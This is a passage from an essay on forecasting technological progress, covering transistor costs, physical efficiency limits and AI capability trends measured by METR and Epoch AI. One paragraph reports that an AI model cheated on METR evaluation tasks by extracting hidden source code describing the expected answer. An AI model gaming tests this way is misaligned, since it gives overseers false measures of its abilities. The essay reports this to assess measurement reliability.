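The two Nvidia graphics cards already compared with Moravec's forecasts offer a rough check. The $699 GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 had about 12 billion transistors, and the $1,999 RTX 5090 of 2025 had 92 billion. The price per transistor fell by about 63 percent in just under eight years, or 12 percent a year before inflation. That is a 2.7-fold fall, compared with about 50-fold at the historical rate of 39 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond's model implies a sevenfold fall even at the pessimistic end of its 95 percent range, with the widest allowance for correlated shocks. The cards'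 prices also cover memory and a large profit margin, so this is not a measure of manufacturing cost. But it suggests that the price per transistor, one of the steadiest series in the hindcasts, later broke its trend.

### What parallel and specialised chips saved

The multicore chips that followed the clock-speed stall could do more work per joule because each core was simpler. The National Research Council compares Intel's i486 with the later Pentium 4 after removing the effect of smaller transistors. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast but used 23 times as much power, so each instruction took about four times the energy. Doubling the transistors in one processor gave only about 50 percent more speed, whereas two processors can do twice the work of one.

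They can do so only if the work divides. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n processors, the computer architect Gene Amdahl's formula gives

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

If 90% of a program's work can be done in parallel, 16 processors run it 6.4 times faster than one processor, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Programmers also had to rewrite software to use multiple processors.

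Specialised chips do more work in each clock cycle. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, runs at 1.83 GHz, less than half the speed of Intel's 2004 Pentium, but performs about 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle. Much of the gain comes from sharing control circuits among many arithmetic units, which reduces the overhead of each operation but narrows what the chip can do, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They estimate that the H100 still uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs, so further specialisation might yield perhaps one more tenfold gain.

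Lower precision also helps, because the circuitry in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers could save a factor of 64, but only two more halvings are possible after that. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, the raw speed of graphics processors grew about 20 percent a year, and reduced precision and specialised arithmetic units added further gains. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the RTX 5090 does only about 3.3 times as much per dollar as the 1080 Ti, a doubling every 4.6 years before adjusting for inflation.

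### A successor or a new measure?

In each of the four cases, something else kept improving, but it did not help everyone who had relied on the old trend.

| What slowed | What kept improving | Who benefited | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Work done by many processors together | Users of graphics, simulations and web servers | Users of programs that run one step at a time |
| Efficiency at full load | Efficiency in typical use | Laptop owners | Operators of busy data centres |
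| Disk density | Flash memory | Phone and laptop buyers | Archives that need cheap bulk storage |
| Cost per transistor | Low-precision operations per dollar | Developers of neural networks | Scientists who need high precision |

One way to tell a successor from a change of measure is to check whether people wanted the new function before the old trend slowed. By 2000, many people were paying for graphics and scientific simulation, so parallel chips served an existing demand. Hardly anyone was buying 4-bit multiplication then, so counting it now changes the measure. A forecast of "operations per dollar" made in 2000 would look accurate or inaccurate today depending on the numerical precision used, which the forecaster probably didn't specify.

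These cases also provide little evidence about the arrival of unknown technologies. Multicore processors, graphics chips and AI chips all use silicon CMOS, arranged differently. They show that engineers can find gains elsewhere when one source runs out, which is useful evidence for forecasts a decade ahead, but they don't add to the short list of successful changes from one kind of computing device to another. Flash did replace a different technology, but it was on sale long before progress in disks stalled.

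### AI chips and the memory shortage of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent range 1.4 to 2.3). Performance here is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision does not count as an improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this rate in November 2026.

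This record is short, and most of the growth came from one product generation. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year instead of 49. However, a longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch finds Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is also roughly 49 percent growth a year. The figures are for theoretical peak performance, and for Google's and Amazon's chips they use what the companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

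Energy efficiency has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every two years, and in 2026 Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a growth rate of roughly 40 percent a year.

Memory prices, by contrast, rose as manufacturers moved capacity to memory for AI servers. The market researcher TrendForce reported that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast of a further 55 to 60 percent rise in the next quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4 percent higher, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If those shipments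 are measured in bits, the average price per bit was about 4.5 times its level a year earlier, though part of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

In the random-walk model, with the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond estimated for DRAM, a rise this large in one year is about five standard deviations above the expected change, so it should almost never happen. The rise also undid more than three years of progress at the historical rate, even though engineers had lost no knowledge of how to make memory.

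The model would carry the whole increase forward permanently, which is probably wrong because high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories. But relief may be slow. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in October that industry sources expected supply from leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. TrendForce's forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) compound to a further price rise of 19 to 51 percent by the end of 2027. Epoch's price-performance series ends just as the surge begins, so it shows little of the shortage's effect on the cost of AI hardware.

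### A limit that needs no named device

Some physical limits apply to a whole class of machines, including ones nobody has invented. A forecaster can use such a limit to rule out some outcomes without knowing which devices will be built.

Rolf Landauer of IBM found the best-known one in 1961. Suppose that a memory cell holds a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer erases it by setting it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat Q released into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which means that

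Q/T ≥ k ln 2, so Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit.

The derivation assumes that both values of the bit are equally likely and that the surroundings stay at a fixed temperature. A computer reaches the minimum only by erasing infinitely slowly. Cooling the chip does not help on Earth, because although a colder chip releases less heat per bit, even an ideal refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at the outside temperature. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could avoid it, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

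### The nearer limit for silicon

Real transistors need far more energy than Landauer's minimum. A barrier of only kT ln 2 would be too low to stop thermal motion from flipping bits, and the chip must also charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues therefore add two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

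They gave each quantity a plausible range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the supply voltage, and drew random values from those ranges thousands of times. The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit operations, that is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is large, since one standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

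| Limit | Gain over the H100 | Doublings | Years at a 2-year doubling | Years at a 2.6-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, one standard deviation below | 41-fold | 5.4 | 11 | 14 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 207-fold | 7.7 | 15 | 20 |
| CMOS, one standard deviation above | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 20 | 26 |
| Landauer, 1,000 erased bits per operation | 250,000-fold | 17.9 | 36 | 47 |
| Landauer, 16 erased bits per operation | 16-millionfold | 23.9 | 48 | 62 |

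*Years count from the H100's release in 2022. The CMOS estimates are from Ho and colleagues; the rest is arithmetic.*

On the central estimate, CMOS would run out of efficiency gains between about 2037 and 2042. Progress would probably slow before then, as it did for clock speed. The estimate covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge, erase bits and keep memory separate from logic. A successor that doesn't meet all of these conditions could be more efficient than the estimate allows. Landauer's limit applies to every machine that erases bits, but converting it into a limit on operations requires a guess about how many bits each operation erases, and different guesses move the date by more than a decade.

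An energy limit also caps price-performance. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. A 207-fold gain in efficiency as well would bring the fall to about 2,300-fold, the most CMOS could deliver at constant electricity prices. If price-performance doubled every 1.7 years, reaching that limit would take 19 years.

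### More researchers for every doubling

Moore's law faces physical limits, and it also takes more and more research to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this research effort by adding up the research budgets of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and dividing by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives an "effective" number of researchers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the density of transistors kept growing about 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed only about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

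Research budgets are a crude measure of the effort needed to double chip density, because they also pay for work that has little to do with density, such as designing chips for new products. This unrelated work could explain the whole increase between 1971 and 2014 only if it grew from none of the research to about 94 percent of it. Rival firms also duplicate one another's efforts, but that duplication is part of the cost of a doubling as long as several firms compete.

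A more basic objection is that the result depends on measuring growth proportionally. Going from one billion transistors to two billion adds a million times as many as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than before. Counting the transistors added may be the fairer way to judge the researchers, but for someone extending an exponential trend, what matters is how much research effort the next doubling takes.

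In the earlier feedback model with diminishing returns, these figures imply a φ of about 0.81, close to the 0.76 that follows from Kurzweil's numbers. If the number of researchers had stopped growing in 2014, density would rise about 15-fold over the following decade instead of 33-fold, and about 300-fold over 30 years instead of 36,000-fold.

The research workforce cannot keep growing at its old rate indefinitely. An 18-fold rise in 43 years is about 7 percent a year, much faster than the population grew. At that rate, a field that employed one worker in a thousand would need four out of every five within a century if the total workforce stayed constant. Machines may take over some of the research, but a forecaster then has to predict that too. Spending on AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate indefinitely either. Training compute for leading AI models has grown fivefold a year, partly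 because training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, a $1 billion training bill would grow to exceed the output of the world economy within ten years.

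## Trends in AI capability as a current test

AI forecasters face the same problem as the 1950 forecaster. They extend a curve of measured capability without knowing which training methods will produce future gains. The methods have already changed once. Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger networks on more text. Then they turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and produced "reasoning" models that work through a problem in steps. The gains that followed came largely without larger training runs (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

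AI is harder to forecast than calculation because intelligence has no natural unit. Forecasters have therefore either predicted the hardware and guessed how much of it intelligence requires, or constructed a measure of capability and extrapolated its trend.

### From hardware to intelligence

Moravec's dates for brain-scale hardware were an early example of the hardware approach. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a much more elaborate one in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model runs as follows:

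1. Estimate how much computing the AI does when it runs. Cotra took about 10^15 operations a second for the human brain and guessed that a transformative model would need roughly ten times as much.
2. Estimate how much computing it takes to train such a model, using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.
3. Reduce that requirement over time as algorithms improve. She assumed that it halves every two to three years, up to a limit.
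4. Estimate how much computing the largest training run can afford. She assumed that computing per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, and that spending reaches $1 billion by 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output.
5. For each year, find the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

The anchors in the second step differ enormously. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 in total, which gives the "lifetime" anchor before any adjustment. The "evolution" anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to three anchors based on how neural networks learn:

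training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Training takes more computation when each example lasts longer, and some skills give feedback only after a long time. If a model performs 10^16 operations a second and needs 10^14 examples, training takes 10^30 operations when each example lasts one second and 10^33 when each lasts 1,000 seconds. Cotra considered examples lasting from one second to many years, and her overall median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2052.

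Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, attacked the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main argument was that an AI will use computation so differently from a brain that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI will need. He compared the method to noting that the brain runs on about 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. How much computing an AI needs depends on its algorithm, and a discovery could reduce that amount by a factor that can't be found in past trends. He also pointed out that forecasts of this kind tend to put AI about 30 years away, whenever people make them.

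Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied that the model is more useful for setting bounds than for choosing a date. If existing methods would work with enough computing, the date when that much becomes affordable is a soft upper limit, and a better algorithm would only bring AI sooner. Computing is also more closely tied to AI than electrical power is, since larger training runs had repeatedly produced better models.

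The reply saves part of the model only if existing methods are sufficient at some affordable scale, which is the point in dispute. Forecasters can predict how much computing will be affordable by extending a long record of improvement. They have no such record for the amount of computing that intelligence requires, so they have to use biology as a substitute. Yudkowsky's objection removes most of the support for this second forecast but does not affect the first.

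By 2022, Cotra had already brought her median date forward to about 2040. One input to her forecast, the rate of algorithmic progress, changed a great deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing needed falls about 180-fold in five years, compared with fourfold if it halves every 2.5 years.

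Different growth rates give very different forecast dates. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 add up to about 1.3 doublings a year, with 0.4 from cheaper hardware, 0.4 from algorithms and 0.5 from spending. At that pace, crossing a millionfold gap, which takes 20 doublings, would take about 15 years. Training computing has recently grown fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, and algorithms at the faster rate would add another 1.5. Together they would cross the same gap in about five years, if the growth could last that long.

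Training runs have passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI. Epoch estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 500 times the lifetime anchor and 1/2,000 of the 10^30 in the example above. But models trained at this scale already write software that would take skilled people hours to write. This fits Karnofsky's reading of the anchors as loose upper limits better than it fits using them to find a median.

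### How METR measures a time horizon

The alternative is to measure what AI systems can do. Ordinary tests make this difficult over long periods because models soon score nearly full marks. Each harder replacement then uses a scale that analysts cannot compare with the last, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of every task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. This puts the easy tasks that suited GPT-2 in 2019 on the same scale as programming jobs that take a day, much as Nordhaus used calculation by hand to compare different machines.

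METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI system six times on every task, and reviewers check for cheating. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, METR fits a logistic curve for each model that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

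P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon at 50 percent success and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date for the leading models, which gives a doubling time.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the AI can work unattended for two hours.

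The choice of a 50 percent success rate also matters a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of 719 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. These values imply a β of 0.6, and the same curve would give 18 minutes at 90 percent success and about 20 seconds at 99 percent. The last number is only an extrapolation, since METR says that measuring such high reliability would take many more very short tasks. But a company that cannot check an AI's work has more reason to care about the horizons at high success rates than about the widely quoted 50 percent horizon.

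### Three doubling times and one check

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and noted that the growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated shorter doubling times for recent years.

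| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (Kwa and colleagues) | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 39-fold |
| Since 2023 (METR, January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold |
| Since 2024 (METR, January 2026) | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,000-fold |

*The growth columns are arithmetic from the doubling times.*

At these rates, the time horizon three years after Opus 4.6 would be about 12 weeks, two years and 30 years of full-time human work, respectively. In January 2026, METR still estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. A single trend line through all the data therefore hides the recent speed-up, just as one hid the slowdown in computing's energy efficiency.

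A simple check uses two Anthropic models released 346 days apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. With a doubling time of T days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is

60 × 2^(346/T) minutes

which gives about 190 minutes for T = 207, 370 for T = 131 and 890 for T = 89. METR measured 719. The slow rate was nearly four times too low, and would have needed another 13 months to reach that value. The actual growth works out at one doubling every 97 days.

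This favours the faster rates, but less than it seems to. METR first estimated Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, or 870 minutes, which would have almost matched the 89-day forecast. It later revised the measurement by correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

The forecast is also uncertain because it starts from a single model. METR's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 32 to 106 minutes, so the 89-day forecast for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from about 470 to 1,570 minutes. The measured result for Opus 4.6 is even less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a range of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". If the true values were 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours for Opus 4.6, growth would have been slightly slower than the 207-day rate, but this would require large errors in opposite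 directions.

The 207-day doubling time was a real forecast for the 346 days, and it failed. The 89-day doubling time was not a forecast for most of that period, because METR fitted it to models released through November 2025, about four-fifths of the way through. Both can be tested on the 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January data. Over those days, the 89-day doubling time predicts a rise to 565 minutes and the 207-day doubling time a rise to about 410. The result was higher than both, but 73 days is too short to judge a trend with errors this large.

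METR's change of tasks also affected the rate. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones, because the estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell while those for recent models rose. The two calculations also used slightly different sets of models.

### When the yardstick is too short

METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model solves nearly everything, a few results determine the estimate, which may exceed the length of the longest task.

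In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. The second figure is about 24 times the first, a difference of 4.6 doublings. That equals over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or about two and a half years if it doubles every 207 days. A forecaster cannot tell from such a measurement whether the trend has continued.

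Errors in the human times are less damaging. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and poorly known times. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If every human time is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the slope stays the same. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because their speed would make those tasks look easier than they are and METR would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

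More fundamentally, critics question what the horizon measures. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to ranking problems by human time, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and few of which have a penalty for mistakes. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, so the evidence supports the direction of progress more than any particular number of hours.

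In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, which covers public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse at judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Good performance on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well models do the parts of research where nobody can quickly check the answer.

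### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids depending on one set of tasks. It combines many benchmarks with a statistical model in which

expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

C is the capability of an AI model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark and α is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from the scores. Epoch can add a new benchmark to the scale once models already on the scale have taken it, so the index can continue when old benchmarks become too easy.

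The frontier has risen about 14 to 16 points a year on Epoch's scale since 2024. Epoch set the scale by giving two models the values 130 and 150, so a point has no meaning by itself, and a steady rise in points need not mean steady progress in anything that people want. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon has corresponded to a rise of about five points. By that conversion, 14 to 16 points a year equals a doubling every 114 to 130 days, which is close to the rate METR found for the period since 2023 and slower than the rate it found for the period since 2024.

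The agreement between the two measures is some reassurance that METR's choice of tasks did not create the trend. This reassurance is limited because both measures rely on work with checkable answers, and because the conversion between them is based on models whose horizons METR could still measure. Epoch's data insight *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also estimates that the frontier in Epoch's own series rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

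### Why extrapolation has done well so far

People who expected growth to slow have mostly been wrong. The switch to reasoning models changed how developers obtained the gains, but the horizon kept growing, and faster than before. Even forecasters close to the data have been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making new forecasts, the researcher was already calling them much too conservative.

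METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. That is a good reason to leave a ceiling out of the fit, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

The rate of improvement since 2024 is estimated from only about two years of data. In the random-walk model, most of the error in a ten-year forecast would therefore come from not knowing the true rate. The switch to reasoning models is also only a mild test of extrapolation, because they still run on the same kind of neural network and the same chips. The switch is more like a new processor design than the replacement of the vacuum tube.

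The trend may also be partly self-fulfilling. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing over time-horizon scores and spending heavily to keep the curve rising. As with Moore's law, a shared target can steady real progress, but it can also encourage companies to improve their scores more than the abilities those scores are meant to measure.

### Growth that rising inputs paid for

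Much of the trend has depended on rapid growth in training compute. If progress is proportional to the logarithmic growth rate of compute, then growth of twofold a year instead of fivefold would slow progress to 43 percent of its earlier pace, since ln 2/ln 5 = 0.43. A doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to 207 days, the doubling time in the original study. Algorithmic progress would reduce the slowdown if it continued regardless of growth in compute, but researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

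Money for more computing has not yet run short. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Such revenue growth can sustain investment for some years, though not indefinitely.

Reinforcement learning may have provided a separate one-time boost. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the recent pace depended on scaling up this kind of training from a small base, and would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once it took a sizable share of computing. If that share rises from 1 to 50 percent in two years while total computing grows fivefold a year, computing for reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. The share can then only double once more, so growth has to fall back towards fivefold a year, which is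 less than half as fast in logarithmic terms. METR's November update shows no sign of such a slowdown on checkable tasks, but the predicted slowdown could come as late as 2027.

### Reliability in real research

The better evidence against extrapolation comes from AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a rapid rise between March and October 2026 in how often coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) completed real research tasks on their own. A rough calculation with METR's logistic curve, using the middle of each range of task lengths, indicates that the 50 and 80 percent horizons may have moved differently.

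| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

*The success rates are OpenAI's estimates. The horizons are calculated from them.*

The 50 percent horizon doubles about every five months, slower than METR's recent rates but still exponential. The 80 percent horizon barely moves because success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. Both 80 percent values lie far below the task lengths used to estimate them, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

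Naam's more detailed estimate is similar. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take a person new to the project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would explain much of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

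A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a constant gap of that size would only delay real-world performance by 15 to 22 months at METR's recent rates. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the real 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts did. If he is right, a company that needs dependable work would get the wrong forecast by extending the benchmark trend. A few months of data from companies that chose what to publish cannot settle this, but such data address the question more directly than another year of benchmark scores would.

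### When AI does the research

AI might also speed up its own development, in which case projections from past growth would underestimate future progress. The most direct test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 percent of the increase in pace to AI.

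Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Rodriguez says METR ruled out extra computing as the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

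It is also hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see a jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, whereas Anthropic's unreleased models point to a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year. A single jump of 15 points on top of that would give a rise of 30 after one year, and so would doubling the rate. After two years, the total rise would be 45 points with the jump and 60 with the faster rate. At five points per doubling, that is an eightfold difference in the horizon, so another year of data would be very useful.

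Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, now at METR, as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", far sooner than the earlier estimate of 2052. The same article reports that most people in the field who fear such extreme risks still think the risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

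Whether feedback produces an explosion depends on how research effort responds. In the earlier model with diminishing returns, knowledge W grows as dW/dt = cN × W^φ, where N is research effort. If AI makes N rise in proportion to W^a, then

dW/dt = c′ × W^(φ + a)

with c′ a constant. Growth is faster than exponential if φ + a is above 1, and eventually slower if it is below. With φ = 0.8, close to the values for chips, a only has to exceed 0.2. A tenfold increase in knowledge would then have to raise effective research effort by just 58 percent. This makes an explosion look easy, but nobody knows φ for AI research, and a need not stay constant.

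Bottlenecks can push *a* towards zero. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in his own name and noting that colleagues disagree, explains why faster coding need not speed up research in proportion. Under Amdahl's formula, originally for parallel processors, if coding takes half of the work and AI does it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding could only double its speed. To go further, AI has to take over the other half. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35 percent of those that involved launching runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

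## Choosing a forecasting method when the technology is unknown

METR extends a curve of measured capability, while Cotra's model is based on computing, spending and algorithms. Each approach needs information the other doesn't, so the better choice depends on what the forecaster knows.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | How it usually fails | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
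| Extrapolation over time | A long record of a functional measure | The rate changes | Any degree of ignorance, if the record spans earlier changes of technology |
| Models driven by production or research | A tested link between inputs and progress, and a forecast of the inputs | The input forecast is wrong, or the link is not causal | Several known candidates |
| Comparison with similar cases | Past cases chosen without regard to how they ended | The cases are biased or not really similar | Technologies nobody has conceived |
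| Engineering roadmap | A known design and a list of unsolved problems | One problem proves much harder than planned | A known candidate with unsolved engineering |
| Expert elicitation | People who understand the candidates | Experts are overconfident and share the same opinions | Known candidates, solved or unsolved |
| Scenarios | Plausible accounts of different futures | The list omits what happens, or a vivid story seems likelier than it is | Technologies nobody has conceived |
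| Robust planning | A list of futures and the cost of each action in each | The list is too narrow, or caution costs too much | Any case where the probabilities are doubtful |

When nobody can tell which of several candidate technologies will win, the trend in the function they would perform is a good starting point, and a model of its inputs can improve on it. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, for example, forecasts the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers conditional on how much of each people install. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, recommend splitting a quantity whenever opposing forces act on it. Road deaths rise as people drive farther and fall as cars get safer, so an analyst can forecast miles driven and deaths per mile separately. In the one study they cite, splitting cut errors by 64 percent,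 but only for the nine of 12 series whose parts looked easier to forecast than the whole. For computing, the natural split is into spending and computing per dollar.

Roadmaps and expert surveys are more useful when engineers have a design but cannot yet make it work, because the engineers can list the obstacles. Both methods can still be badly wrong, as the chip industry's 2005 roadmap was about clock speeds. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 predicted wind costs in 2050 that were half what experts had predicted five years earlier. Averaging forecasts from several independent experts helps a little, reducing errors by 12 percent compared with a typical expert across seven studies that Armstrong and colleagues review.

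Forecasters can't draw up a roadmap from a design or ask experts to judge a device if nobody has conceived the technology. They can still extend the record of how well earlier technologies performed the same function, compare with other technologies, and make plans that allow for several outcomes. Doyne Farmer says in the Hear This Idea interview *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress* that most technologies don't improve steadily, so forecasters have to check that the record shows steady improvement before extending it.

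### Trend by default, or a cause first?

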